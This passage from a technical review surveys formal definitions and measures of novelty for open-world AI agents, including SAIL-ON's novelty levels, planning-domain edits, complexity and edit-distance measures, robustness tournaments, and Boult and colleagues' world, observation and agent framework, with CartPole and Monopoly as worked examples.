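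Langley regards learning as a search through possible models, in which each step changes the current model to produce a new candidate. A catalog of transformations can therefore help a researcher create novelties and help an agent explain what it sees. An agent whose catalog contains "an existing process has a new rate" can try different rates, but it will never propose a new process unless the catalog also contains "a new process exists." Langley didn't write the catalog in a formal language, though he said a full theory would need one.

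### Novelty as an edit to a planning domain

Molineaux and colleagues supplied such a language in 2023. It extends the languages that researchers use to write planning domains, so its operators have preconditions and effects like the one for paying a jail fine. An environment in this framework is a pair $\langle d, sg \rangle$. The domain $d$ contains the types of objects, the properties and relations, the operators, the events and the continuous processes. The scenario generator $sg$ determines how each episode starts and how the environment scores the agents. A transformation $t$ turns one environment into another:

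$$\text{apply}(t, d, sg) = \langle d', sg' \rangle$$

Thirty kinds of transformation change the domain, for example by adding a precondition, removing an action or altering the probability of an event. A few others change the scenario generator. A novelty is a sequence of these transformations.

One example gives each agent in CartPole a limited budget for pushing. Originally, the push operator requires the agent to control the cart, and its effect is to increase the cart's velocity by the agent's force. Four edits introduce the budget:

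1. Add a quantity, the push budget, for each agent.
2. Add a precondition to push: the agent's budget must be greater than its force.
3. Add an effect to push: the budget falls by the force.
4. Set every agent's budget to 100 at the start of an episode.

With a force of 1, the agent can push 99 times. Its budget is then 1, and it can't push again because the budget must be greater than 1. An agent that knows nothing about budgets may find the cart and pole in the same positions and at the same speeds as before, yet be unable to push. As with Ann's debt in Monopoly, its vocabulary represents two different situations as the same state. As the four edits show, its model lacks a quantity, a precondition, an effect and a starting value.

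Molineaux and colleagues then wrote a formal test for each of the eight levels. For example, a change counts as an object novelty only if the new type or property matters to the workings of the environment, such as by appearing in the preconditions of an action. A new color that nothing depends on doesn't qualify. The tests don't always match the framework's examples and verbal definitions. The push budget is one of the framework's examples of an action novelty, but the formal test for that level requires that the tested agent be of a type that can't perform the changed action, and the budget applies to every agent. Any replacement of the scoring rule passes the test for goals, including one that changes what the tested agent is scored on, although the verbal definition is mainly about other agents.

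This framework defines novelty as a difference between two environments. Under SAIL-ON's working definition, by contrast, lending would be novel to one Monopoly agent but familiar to another whose designer had included it. Molineaux and colleagues object that researchers then can't compare two agents on the "same" novelty unless both have had identical experiences. If the novelty is the list of edits, every agent faces the same one, other laboratories can reproduce it, and a program can generate new ones at random. However, researchers can't tell from the edits how well prepared a particular agent is. Another objection, found in formal theories of novelty from 2020–2021, is that any theory that generates novelties must leave some out.

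The edits depend on how the original domain was written. Molineaux and colleagues observed that different ways of writing an environment sometimes put the same change in different levels, and that an agent that has learned its own description may divide the world in yet another way. The language also cannot describe what an agent is able to observe. If a robot loses satellite positioning, for example, the physical world has not changed, so the framework has no edit for the loss. The program's list also omits perception, although Langley had included it in 2019.

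### How complex is the domain?

A classification doesn't measure how difficult a novelty is, so Doctor, Task and colleagues, a group from the program, tried to approach difficulty through the complexity of the domain. Complexity describes the whole space of possibilities, and difficulty is the challenge that a specific novelty poses within it. They hoped that knowing a domain's complexity would help predict difficulty. They also separated *intrinsic* complexity, which belongs to the domain regardless of who acts in it, from *extrinsic* complexity, which depends on the agent's skills and goals.

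Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains*, turned the idea into three measures:

- *Dimensionality* is the size of the problem. One version is the base-10 logarithm of the number of possible states.
- *Sparsity* concerns how rare success is. For CartPole, they estimate the share of possible action sequences that keep the pole up.
- *Diversity* concerns how varied the information is, which they estimate with entropy, a measure of how evenly outcomes are spread.

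By the first measure, ordinary CartPole scores 6, because the calculation allows 100 cart positions, 100 pole angles and 10 values for each of their speeds, which makes a million states. A three-dimensional version scores 24, and a Minecraft task in which the agent has to craft a pogo stick scores 60. For Monopoly, the calculation gives an upper bound of about $10^{80}$ states. These figures depend on how finely one divides continuous quantities. With 1,000 cart positions instead of 100, ordinary CartPole would score 7, even though the game would be the same.

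Such measures can miss much of a novelty's effect on an agent, as a comparison within CartPole shows. When Doctor and colleagues raised gravity from 9.8 to 250 meters per second squared, the share of successful action sequences barely changed, from 0.117 to 0.112, and the entropy of the observations fell from 20.6 to 17.6. In the three-dimensional version, the share was 0.054 and the entropy 100. By these measures, high-gravity CartPole is nearly the same domain as the original. In earlier experiments, though, average performance fell by about half when gravity increased this much for a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns the value of each action by trial and error.

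Complexity may still help to compare domains. It didn't predict the effect of this change because the number of possible situations stayed much the same while the right response to each changed. Doctor, Task and colleagues also give an example of added complexity reducing difficulty. A boulder adds a new class of object to a maze, but can make the maze easier by blocking a wrong path.

### How much must the agent rewrite?

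If a novelty's difficulty depends on the agent, it could also be measured by how much the agent has to change. *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty* (Alspector, 2021) proposed comparing the agent's representation of the world before and after the agent adapts. The more editing the representation needs, the harder the novelty should be.

The idea comes from algorithmic information theory, in which the complexity $K(s)$ of a string $s$ is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The conditional complexity $K(s_1|s_2)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s_1$ when given $s_2$. Let $s_{\text{old}}$ be the best solution an agent could have reached in training and $s_{\text{new}}$ the shortest one that performs acceptably after the change. Alspector begins with a ratio adapted from work by François Chollet on measuring intelligence:

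$$GD = \frac{K(s_{\text{new}} \mid s_{\text{old}})}{K(s_{\text{new}})}$$

If the old solution already contains the new one, the ratio is close to 0. If the old solution is no help, the ratio is close to 1. No program can compute $K$ in general, so Alspector replaces it with the length of a compressed description, much as a zip file gives an upper limit on how short a document can be. With $C_{\text{old}}$ and $C_{\text{new}}$ for the compressed lengths of the two representations, one version of the *representation edit distance* is

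$$RED = \frac{C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose an agent's compressed model of Monopoly takes up 1,000 bits, and 1,250 after the agent adds debts, lending and repayment. The distance is 250/1,250, or 0.2. But changing the jail fine from 50 to 23 leaves the model about the same length, so the formula gives approximately 0 even though the old model was wrong. Alspector suggests the subtraction only as one possible way to count edits, and counting the symbols that changed would register the new fine.

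Counting edits more accurately would still not explain the Boardwalk example, because recoloring one property takes fewer edits than recoloring both but matters much more to an agent that derives its strategy from its model. A small edit can also be hard to find, as with a loaded die, which changes only a few probabilities. Alspector divides the edit distance by the sum of two terms, one for prior knowledge and one for relevant experience, and calls the result "adaptability" in one place and "difficulty of adaptation" in another.

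The distance also depends on the task. In Alspector's coronavirus example, people who already knew about infectious diseases needed to learn very little before they could adopt quarantine and handwashing, but vaccine developers needed to learn the structure of the virus down to the molecular level. The paper's examples are notional, and Alspector says that the measure still needs experimental tests.

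### Changing the rules for fixed strategies

A third approach measures how much a change disrupts agents that don't adapt to it. In *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026) ran tournaments between fixed strategies, first under ordinary rules and then under changed ones.

Their first game was the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players independently choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $R$ if both cooperate and $P$ if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. The ordinary payoffs were $T=10$, $R=6$, $P=1$ and $S=0$. With these payoffs, defecting is the better choice in any single round, but two cooperators do better than two defectors. Thirty strategies played each other for 100 rounds per pair, under these payoffs and 20 altered sets. The second game was two-player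 Texas Hold'em poker. Ten strategies played 1,000 hands per pair under the normal rules and five changed versions.

Let $A^-(i,m)$ be the score of strategy $i$ against strategy $m$ under ordinary rules and $A_j^+(i,m)$ its score under change $j$. The two players' scores always add up to 1, so 0.5 is a draw. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the score is the share of games won. In poker, it is the share of the money at the end. With $n$ strategies, the *robustness* of strategy $i$ under change $j$ is

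$$r_i^{(j)} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{m \neq i} A_j^+(i,m),$$

and the *global impact* of the change is

$$\text{Impact}(j) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq m} \left| A_j^+(i,m) - A^-(i,m) \right|.$$

Global impact is the average amount by which the scores moved, in either direction. Robustness is the average score after the change, regardless of the score before it. A strategy that falls from 0.8 to 0.6 therefore has higher robustness than one that stays at 0.5. To correct for this, Kejriwal and colleagues also consider how much a strategy's scores vary and how close they stay to its normal level.

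Multiplying all four payoffs by 100 had no effect on the scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two other changes had minimal impact, four had moderate impact and seven had high impact. The relative size of $T$ and $S$ accounts for all 14 results, although Kejriwal and colleagues don't point this out. The three changes with little or no impact kept $T$ greater than $S$, the four with moderate impact made them equal, and the seven with high impact made $S$ greater than $T$.

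The reason is that players who make the same choice in a round get the same payoff, so only rounds with different choices can separate them. If player $i$ is the only defector in $n_i$ rounds and player $m$ in $n_m$ rounds, the difference between their totals is

$$(T - S)(n_i - n_m).$$

A fixed strategy that ignores the payoffs makes the same moves when they change, so $n_i$ and $n_m$ stay the same and only the sign of $T-S$ can affect the scores. If the sign reverses, winners and losers trade places, and a score of 0.7 becomes 0.3. If $T$ equals $S$, every score becomes 0.5.

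The same arithmetic explains much of what Kejriwal and colleagues found about robustness. The strategies that always cooperate or always defect had the widest range of scores, from about 0.35 to 0.65. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's last move, had a very narrow range. It never defects alone more often than its opponent does, and at most one time less often. The two therefore finish nearly level under any payoffs, even if tit-for-tat has no ability to cope with new rules.

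Kejriwal and colleagues also report that the scores of 27 of the 30 strategies shifted significantly at the 99% level. But the 20 changes happen to balance: seven keep $T$ above $S$, seven reverse them and six make them equal. A payoff-blind strategy that normally scores $a$ will average

$$\frac{7a + 7(1-a) + 6(0.5)}{20} = 0.5$$

whatever the value of $a$. A test that compares this average with the normal score mainly detects that the strategy didn't score 0.5 to begin with.

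Relative scores can also hide a large loss. In one altered game, players got 20,000 each if their choices differed and 60 each if they matched. Every strategy scored 0.5, but the choice of strategy still greatly affected what players earned. Two players who always cooperated would draw while giving up 99.7% of the available payoff. Kejriwal and colleagues nonetheless take the equal scores to mean that the choice of strategy no longer mattered. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma isn't zero-sum either, and only the scoring makes it so.

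Poker avoids this problem because one player's gain is the other's loss. Swapping the players' hands before they showed them had the largest impact, about 0.09, followed by restricting players to betting everything or folding after the first three shared cards, at about 0.07. Reordering the ranks of hands, reordering the values of cards and removing all cards below ten had smaller impacts. Reordering the ranks of hands can make a worthless hand beat a full house, which would disrupt the play of anyone who bets according to the strength of their hand, but several of the ten strategies call or raise regardless of what they hold.

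A player that acted at random had the highest average robustness in poker. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that rule changes can't easily harm a strategy with no pattern. But the random player was already strong under the normal rules, where one of the two most elaborate strategies kept only 24% of the money against it and the other also struggled. Since the robustness formula doesn't subtract a player's score from before the change, part of the random player's lead may come from that earlier strength.

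### Is a higher level harder?

The program's first ranking led Langley to the testable hypothesis that agents should recover more easily from changes to what he called structures (object classes and attributes) than from changes to processes (interactions and capabilities). He added that a test would have to specify the agent's task, since a new color in the landscape might make no difference to a vehicle that collects objects.

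In the available results, novelties at the same level vary widely in their effects. The 20 payoff changes all alter how the game scores its players, so under the formal test of Molineaux and colleagues they can all count as goal novelties, the seventh of eight levels. Their impact on fixed strategies ranged from none to a complete reversal of winners and losers. Doctor and colleagues describe a deep Q-network that trained at one strength of gravity and faced another. It needed more layers to perform well if gravity increased, but had much less need of them if gravity decreased, although both changes are at the same level and affect the same quantity.

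Even the lowest level includes easy and hard cases. *The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (2021) proposes a measure of how hard it is to detect a changed physical property in Angry Birds. The measure excludes changes to the birds because an agent can usually identify those after a single shot. Changes to blocks can be harder to detect because the agent may first have to find a shot that reveals the change.

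The order may also depend on which of the agent's tasks is considered. Multiplying every payoff by 100 is obvious to any agent that reads its score, and requires no response. A slightly loaded die takes many rolls to detect, but once an agent has detected it, the agent only needs to update its odds. A ranking by difficulty of detection would put the die above the payoffs, while a ranking by initial surprise would put the payoffs first. The program's papers differ on this point too. In March 2023, Doctor, Task and colleagues wrote that the grades of easy, medium and hard referred to both detection and accommodation, but the paper from that December mentions only accommodation.

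This evidence counts against using a level's number to predict how hard an individual change will be. There could still be a trend on average, since none of these comparisons tested the same agents on changes sampled from every level. Molineaux and colleagues propose generating edits at random, which could provide such a sample if researchers fixed one description of the game beforehand. Otherwise, rewriting the description could move a change to another level without affecting the game or the agent's score.

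## 2020–2021: defining novelty in the world, in what is observed and in the agent

The editing language of Molineaux and colleagues leaves out what an agent can observe. An earlier theory, which DARPA funded, treats observation separately. In *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) ask whether something is novel in the world, in the data that reach the agent, and in the agent's own judgment. Much of the theory consists of naming the ways these answers can differ.

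### From the world to the agent

A task takes place in a *world space* $\mathcal{W}$. Each world state $w_t$ is a list of $d'$ numbers that describes the relevant part of the world at time $t$. The agent has no direct access to this list. It receives an observation

$$x_t = \mathcal{P}(w_t),$$

which is a list of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is at most $d'$. The *perceptual operator* $\mathcal{P}$ stands for the sensors and for any processing of their data before the data reach the agent. Two world states that differ only in something $\mathcal{P}$ leaves out look the same to the agent.

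The agent also has an internal state $s_t$. Its *state recognition function* $f_t$ takes the new observation and the previous internal state, and returns a new internal state and an action:

$$(s_t, a_t) = f_t(x_t, s_{t-1})$$

For a classifier, the action is the class it reports. The set of internal states that mean "this is novel", $\mathcal{N}$, can be empty, as it is for an ordinary classifier that always picks a known class. After the action, a transition function $T(w_t, a_t)$ gives the next world state, though Boult and colleagues warn that a real world may change in ways that nobody's transition function includes.

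The remaining elements lie outside the agent:

- The *experience record* $E_t$ contains every world state the agent has been through up to time $t$. It isn't the agent's memory, which may hold much less.
- The *dissimilarity functions* $D_w$ and $D_o$ give a number, zero or higher, for how much two world states differ as far as the task is concerned. $D_w$ compares the states themselves, and $D_o$ compares what remains of them after $\mathcal{P}$. The thresholds $\delta_w$ and $\delta_o$ set how large a difference has to be before it counts.
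- The *regret functions* give the loss an agent incurs beyond that of the best available action. World regret takes all the facts into account, while observation regret takes the best agent with the same observations as its standard. A separate agent regret covers the shortcomings of a particular agent.

Specifying all these elements gives one theory of novelty for one task. Changing the dissimilarity function gives a different theory, so every task has infinitely many.

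### Three definitions

A state $\check{w}$ is a *world novelty* at time $t$ if

$$\min_{w \in E_{t-1}} D_w(w, \check{w}) > \delta_w.$$

In words, even the most similar state in the record differs from it by more than the threshold. It is an *observation novelty* if the same holds after the perceptual operator:

$$\min_{w \in E_{t-1}} D_o(w, \check{w}) > \delta_o$$

An observation $x$ is an *agent novelty* if $f_t$ puts the agent into a state in $\mathcal{N}$ or can't match $x$ to any internal state. If the agent assigns a new thing to a familiar class, as Dietterich's networks did with the winged elephant, the observation is not an agent novelty, even if the class is wrong.

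Under these definitions, novelty depends on what the agent has experienced, whereas under SAIL-ON's working definition it depends on the assumptions in the agent's model. Suppose a designer gives a Monopoly agent an operator for lending, but the agent has never been in a game with a loan. The first loan violates no assumption in the agent's model, yet it can still be a world novelty because the record of the agent's experience contains nothing like it.

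The record has to stop at $t-1$. In a preprint of the theory, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2021), it runs up to $t$, so the current state would be compared with itself and nothing would ever be novel. Even in the corrected version, if the jail fine changes in game 21 of a trial, the record includes a game with the new fine by game 22, so the new fine is no longer a world novelty. SAIL-ON's evaluators, however, counted every later game as changed. The published paper describes the record as experience of non-novel worlds, which suggests that an evaluator should freeze it when the world changes.

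### The named combinations

Each kind of novelty can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. The CartPole examples below are illustrations.

| World | Observation | Agent | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Unanimous | Wind pushes the cart and the agent reports a change |
| Yes | Yes | No | Ignored | Wind pushes the cart and the agent reports nothing |
| Yes | No | Yes | Imperceptible | A cart the agent can't see gets a heavier pole, and the agent happens to raise an alarm |
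| Yes | No | No | Imperceptible and ignored | The hidden cart changes and the agent reports nothing |
| No | Yes | Yes | Faux | A transmission error garbles the pole's angle and the agent reports a change |
| No | Yes | No | Faux and ignored | The same error occurs and the agent reports nothing |
| No | No | Yes | Faux | Nothing unusual happens, but the agent reports a change |
| No | No | No | No novelty | Nothing unusual happens and the agent reports nothing |

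Whether a novelty is real or faux depends on what the world state includes. The published paper includes the condition of the sensors in $w_t$, so a broken sensor is a change in the world. In the preprint, $\mathcal{P}$ varies over time, so a broken sensor leaves $w_t$ unchanged and produces a faux novelty. SAIL-ON's smart-home tests counted a broken sensor as a real change. *Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* (2021), which applies the framework to handwritten documents, likewise lists sensor changes under world novelty.

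Two more categories of novelty depend on regret. A *managed* novelty is a world novelty that causes almost no regret, whether or not the agent has noticed it. A *nuisance* novelty is one where world regret and observation regret differ significantly.

Boult and colleagues mention an invisible pendulum that hangs above the pole and sometimes hits it. In a hypothetical case, the pendulum is about to strike and only a push to the right would save the pole, but everything the agent can observe favors a push to the left. The agent pushes left and the pole falls. World regret is high because an observer who saw the pendulum would have pushed right. Observation regret is zero because no agent with the same observations could have chosen better. A score based on world regret would penalize the agent for lacking information, so Boult and colleagues want evaluators to avoid such cases or allow for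 them when scoring.

### CartPole with the wrong model

Boult and colleagues apply the framework to CartPole. Their world state contains these quantities:

| Quantity | Ordinary value | Observed by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity | 9.8 | No |
| Mass of the cart | 1.0 | No |
| Mass of the pole per unit of length | 0.1 | No |
| Length of the pole | 1.0 | No |
| Force of a push | 10 | No |
| Sideways force on the cart | 0 | No |
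| Limits on the cart's position | −2.4 and 2.4 | No |
| Limits on the pole's angle | −12° and 12° | No |
| Time step | 0.02 seconds | No |
| Position and velocity of the cart, angle and angular velocity of the pole | Random start between −0.05 and 0.05 | Yes |

Plain distance between two such lists would be a poor measure of dissimilarity. It would depend on the units, and a new starting position would look like a novelty. Boult and colleagues therefore compare what happens next. They take an agent that plays optimally in the old world $w$ and run it in the changed world $\check{w}$. For each observation $\check{x}_t$ that it meets there, they apply the same push $a_t^*$ in both worlds and compare the results:

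$$D_o(w, \check{w}) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x}_{t+1} - \check{x}_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Here $\check{x}_{t+1}$ is the observation that follows the push in the changed world, and $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ is the one that would follow in the old world if its observed quantities were first set to $\check{x}_t$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the run and over different starts. The result is the mean squared error of the old model's one-step-ahead predictions. Two states of the same world always have a dissimilarity of zero, so an unfamiliar position isn't a novelty, just as an unfamiliar trade in Monopoly isn't.

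The agent in the experiments simulates both pushes one step ahead and picks the one that brings the pole closer to upright. It considers the pole's angle and, with a small weight, its angular velocity, but ignores the cart's position and speed. It is *non-adaptive*, meaning it keeps simulating with the old values after the world changes.

To their surprise, Boult and colleagues found that reasonable changes to gravity, the length of the pole or the force of a push didn't affect the agent's performance, even though its simulations were wrong. The equations of motion in the standard simulator explain why. Leaving out a small term for the pole's rotation, the pole's angular acceleration has the same sign as

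$$g \sin\phi - \frac{F}{M}\cos\phi,$$

where $g$ is gravity, $\phi$ the pole's lean to the right, $F$ the total force on the cart to the right and $M$ the combined mass of 1.1. Gravity makes a leaning pole lean further, and pushing the cart toward the lean turns the pole back. With ordinary values, the push is stronger than gravity up to a lean of 43 degrees, but an episode already ends at 12. If gravity doubles, the crossover is at 25 degrees, which is still out of reach. The pole's length changes how fast it turns but has almost no influence on which way. The agent's predictions are therefore wrong, but it still chooses the right push.

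This is consistent with the experiments in which raising gravity to 250 cut a deep Q-network's performance by about half. At that strength, no push can turn back a pole that leans more than about 2 degrees. The network may also have had other weaknesses.

Unlike an error about gravity, a sideways force directly affects which push is best. An error about gravity has mirror-image effects on left and right leans, so upright remains the right place to switch from one push to the other. A sideways force breaks this symmetry. If the force is 4 to the right, a push to the right produces a total of 14 and a push to the left a total of 6, while the agent expects 10 in either case. The agent also ignores the cart's position, so its rule doesn't correct a drift toward the edge. In the experiments, performance fell further as the force grew.

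No policy can succeed once the sideways force exceeds 10. If the force is 12 to the right and the agent constantly pushes left, a force of 2 to the right remains. This tips the pole to the left, and gravity adds to the fall. A pole that starts upright passes the 12-degree limit in about a third of a second. If the force is just above 10 and the pole starts with a slight lean to the right, the agent might keep it up for longer, but the cart would keep accelerating to the right until it left the track.

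### Dissimilarity and harm

In these experiments, adding a sideways force or changing the strength of a push increased dissimilarity, and larger changes increased it more. But dissimilarity doesn't measure whether a change is harmful. In the standard simulator, with the pole near upright, a sideways force of 4 and an increase in the push from 10 to 14 both shift the total force by 4 at every step. Both produce a squared prediction error of about 0.020, although only the sideways force should reduce the agent's performance.

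Doubling gravity produces an error of about 0.00003 when the pole leans by one degree. With $\delta_o$ at 0.001, the sideways force would count as an observation novelty but the doubled gravity wouldn't, at least while the pole stays that close to upright. Boult and colleagues count every change with a dissimilarity above zero as a novelty. That works in a simulator without noise, but with real sensors it would make almost every reading novel.

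Boult and colleagues use regret to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. In CartPole, the loss is 1 when the pole or cart passes its limit and 0 otherwise, and regret is the agent's loss minus that of the best action. This works for the moderate sideways force. But if the force is so strong that every action fails, the best action also has a loss of 1, so regret falls to zero. An evaluator who looked only at regret could classify this change as a managed novelty, so evaluators also need to look at the reward, as Boult and colleagues did in their plots.

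### The second cart

A clear example of an imperceptible novelty is a change to a second cart and pole that the agent can't observe and that never touch the first. Suppose the hidden pole becomes heavier. To compute $D_o$, an evaluator starts the original and changed worlds from the same observation, applies the same push in each and compares the results. The first cart moves identically in both worlds, and $\mathcal{P}$ drops everything about the second cart and pole, so the difference is zero. $D_w$ is positive because it includes the hidden pole.

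The change doesn't affect keeping the visible pole upright, so Boult and colleagues call it a managed imperceptible novelty. It becomes a nuisance if the task also rewards the agent for detecting changes, as SAIL-ON's scores did. An agent that never raises false alarms would then fail every such trial, because nothing it observes could reveal the change.

Some hidden changes become observable later. The new Monopoly rule about improving properties equally, for example, has no visible effect until a player completes a color group and builds. To judge whether an agent could have noticed a change, an evaluator must therefore determine when the change first affected the agent's observations.

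### Is the theory itself a closed world?

Boult and colleagues call their theories *implicit* because they test whether a given state is novel but include no method for producing novelties. Similarly, the equation $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ defines a circle by giving a test for whether any point in the plane lies on it, without giving a method for drawing it. They contrast implicit theories with generative ones such as Langley's, which lists ways to transform an environment. They argue that defined worlds and an enumerable set of transformations between them form a closed world, so any generative theory must be incomplete.

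This argument doesn't hold as stated, because an enumerable set can be infinite. A simple procedure can list every possible computer program, and therefore every world that a computer can simulate. A generative theory's limits come from the language it uses to describe transformations. Molineaux and colleagues can combine their edits endlessly, but no combination describes the loss of satellite positioning.

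The implicit theories have a similar limit. Someone has to choose the world space, its dimensions and the function $D_w$ before computing it. The CartPole world state has no entry for a second cart, so Boult and colleagues had to imagine a larger world to discuss one. If nobody adds the missing dimension, novelty can be missed. In the circle example, the point (1, 0, 5) is five units above the plane, but a test using only $x$ and $y$ would place it on the circle. Similarly, an observer whose world space for Monopoly leaves out debts would miss Ann's debt to Ben, just as the agent does.

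One defense is that the world space belongs to the evaluator, so a world can be closed for the person who runs the test but open for the agent, which knows neither the dimensions nor the dissimilarity function. This defense is sound, but it applies equally to Langley's theory because nobody gives the agent the list of transformations either. Langley also rejects the idea that an open world must be entirely unconstrained, since an agent can't learn from limited experience without some restriction on the models it considers.

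Boult and colleagues can best reply that they offer a template for theories. If someone discovers a missing dimension, the three definitions carry over unchanged to the larger world space. Langley could also extend his list, but a test can be applied to cases its designer never thought of. The clearest example is image recognition, where the set of all possible camera images already includes pictures of objects that nobody has invented, and a dissimilarity function can place such a picture far from all earlier ones. The advantage is smaller for an agent that plays Monopoly, because a space of positions and balances doesn't already contain new actions and obligations. The charge of being closed therefore applies to any single theory of either kind, although an implicit theory with a rich enough world space can cover much more than its designer foresaw.

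### A definition that needs an oracle

Boult and colleagues acknowledge that only an *oracle*, an observer with access to the full record and to $D_w$, can establish that a state is truly novel. The agent also lacks the true $D_o$. It has to learn an approximation or use one its programmers wrote, and it rarely stores everything it has observed.

Such a definition is still useful for testing, because the evaluator has to know the right answer to grade the agent. SAIL-ON's detection scores, for example, require knowing which episodes have changed. In the framework's terms, a false alarm is a faux novelty and a missed change is an ignored one. The framework also lets the evaluator set aside changes that the agent had no means of noticing, which the detection scores alone don't allow.

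*Handwriting Recognition with Novelty* does this without a simulator. The experimenters take world novelty from the labels of their data, so they act as the oracle. They also treat the system's predicted label as the agent's internal state, so agent novelty and observation novelty are the same in this application.

The framework also predicts that novelty will be harder to handle when $D_w$ and $D_o$ disagree. Boult and colleagues give the example of an image that could have many labels but has only one, especially when the label refers to a small part of the scene. The CartPole experiments don't test this prediction.

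Outside a test, nobody has a complete record of the world, so an agent needs a criterion it can apply by itself. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), two of whom helped write the framework, address this problem in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*. They replace the three spaces with one general kind of space, which a researcher can use for the world, the observations or the agent. They ask how many observations an agent needs before it can either confirm one of its hypotheses or reject them all. If it rejects them all, it knows that its set of hypotheses is inadequate.

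In the jail fine example, the agent considered every fine from 1 to 500 for a player with $500. If the player's balance had risen to $520, all 500 hypotheses would have failed, and the agent would have concluded without an oracle that the explanation was outside its set of hypotheses. When the hypotheses involve chance, the agent can't be certain and must set a threshold for how improbable the observations have to be before it rejects a hypothesis.

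This method doesn't supply the missing hypothesis, and it can't distinguish hypotheses that predict the same observations, so the second cart remains undetectable. Prijatelj and colleagues' results cover only processes whose statistics stay the same over time, so they don't directly apply to a world that changes partway through the data.

### Knightian uncertainty

Some researchers doubt that any formal theory can capture what makes an open world difficult. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, argue that machine learning's formalisms leave out *Knightian uncertainty*, which nobody can quantify. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished it from risk, where the possible outcomes have known or measurable probabilities. Lehman and colleagues associate it with "unknown unknowns", and call an agent robust to it if the agent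 succeeds, or at least fails gracefully, in situations nobody could foresee.

The economist Milton Friedman rejected Knight's distinction, arguing that we may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event. Lehman and colleagues reply that a caveman has no basis for estimating when someone will invent the graphics processor, since he has no concept of a computer. Similarly, the Monopoly agent that doesn't know about lending has no basis for assigning a probability to it.

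Their main target is reinforcement learning. Its basic model, the Markov decision process, normally assumes that the agent will work in the same environment in which it trained. The discount factor also makes the distant future almost irrelevant. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts for only about 0.004% as much as an immediate one. Training usually consists of separate episodes, so a robot can gain a little speed by wearing down its motors without losing reward within an episode, even though the damage adds up in continuous use.

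Researchers have relaxed many of these assumptions, but Lehman and colleagues argue that someone still has to anticipate what might change and quantify it. For example, robust reinforcement learning prepares an agent for specified amounts of noise or variation. Meta-learning trains an agent on a distribution of tasks. An optimal agent then identifies which familiar task it faces and applies the solution it already has, so its training doesn't reward the ability to solve a new kind of task.

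They credit open-set recognition with confronting unknown unknowns directly, but object that it doesn't address how to respond once they are detected. In their example, an agent finds an unfamiliar mushroom that shares features with edible ones. A neural network generalizing from those features may classify it as edible, but the sensible choice is to leave it alone. Even an agent that knows the mushroom is new has to decide what to do, and the right response to novelty varies from case to case. The same objection applies to the framework of Boult and colleagues, which defines novelty and measures regret after the fact but doesn't specify how an agent should act.

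Lehman and colleagues' evidence from language models is partly out of date. They cited the ARC puzzles, which require working out a new rule from a few examples, as a test that these models had failed until recently. In 2024 François Chollet, who designed the puzzles, reported a breakthrough score by OpenAI's model o3. This is evidence against the view that such models can't acquire skills that their training data barely covers. It is weaker evidence about worlds whose actions or goals change during use, because the puzzles share a fixed format.

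The positive half of their argument is about evolution, which has no formal theory of risk but has produced organisms that cope with unfamiliar conditions. Zebra mussels, for instance, traveled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks and outcompeted native species. Lehman and colleagues say that machine learning mostly *anticipates and trains*, which means collecting the situations an agent might meet and optimizing one policy for them. Evolution instead *diversifies and filters*. It constantly produces different ways of living, and unforeseen events eliminate the ones that don't work. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts this argument and holds that full adaptation needs both optimization and an open-ended search for novelty.

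Evolution shows that robustness is possible without a formal definition of the problem, but much of that robustness belongs to the evolutionary process as a whole. Trilobites flourished for more than 200 million years and then died out, and the species alive today are the ones that selection has not eliminated. This is of limited help to a single agent that has to handle a new situation correctly the first time. Organisms do inherit some useful general habits, such as mice's fear of open spaces, and Lehman and colleagues suggest that researchers look for artificial equivalents.

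They leave open whether anyone can formalize unknown unknowns, and invite others to prove them wrong. One simple idea is to reserve some probability for "something else". Prijatelj and colleagues add a symbol of this kind to the list of known observations. An agent that gives it a probability of 5% can expect a surprise about once in 20 observations, but it can't calculate the best response because "something else" has no defined consequences.

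*When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) defines a Markov decision process with growing awareness and proves a bound on the agent's regret that is competitive with bounds for methods that never face unknown unknowns. This is a counterexample to the claim that Markov decision processes can't accommodate unknown unknowns at all. But regret is measured against a best policy, so the theorist has to define the whole process in advance, including the parts the agent doesn't know about. In the framework of Boult and colleagues, too, the theorist fully specifies a world that the agent knows only in part.

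Other work represents Knightian uncertainty as a fixed set of possibilities without probabilities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent that prepares for the worst environment in a given set. Its experiments use *bandits*, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs, like a row of slot machines. Suppose one machine pays out half the time, and another pays out between 20% and 90% of the time, with no basis for saying where in that range. The agent chooses the first machine, because the worst case for the second is 20%. It doesn't need to invent probabilities, so the method fits Knight's description of uncertainty that nobody can measure. But someone still has to list the machines and set the range, so the method doesn't help with a possibility that nobody has thought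 of.

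## 2021–2023: agents facing changed rules in Monopoly

In SAIL-ON's Monopoly tests, builders had to prepare their agents for rule changes that the evaluators kept secret, which is a small version of the problem Lehman and colleagues describe. The tests recorded how often an agent detected a new rule and how many games it won afterward, and agents that did well on one measure often did not do well on the other.

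### The simulator and its changed rules

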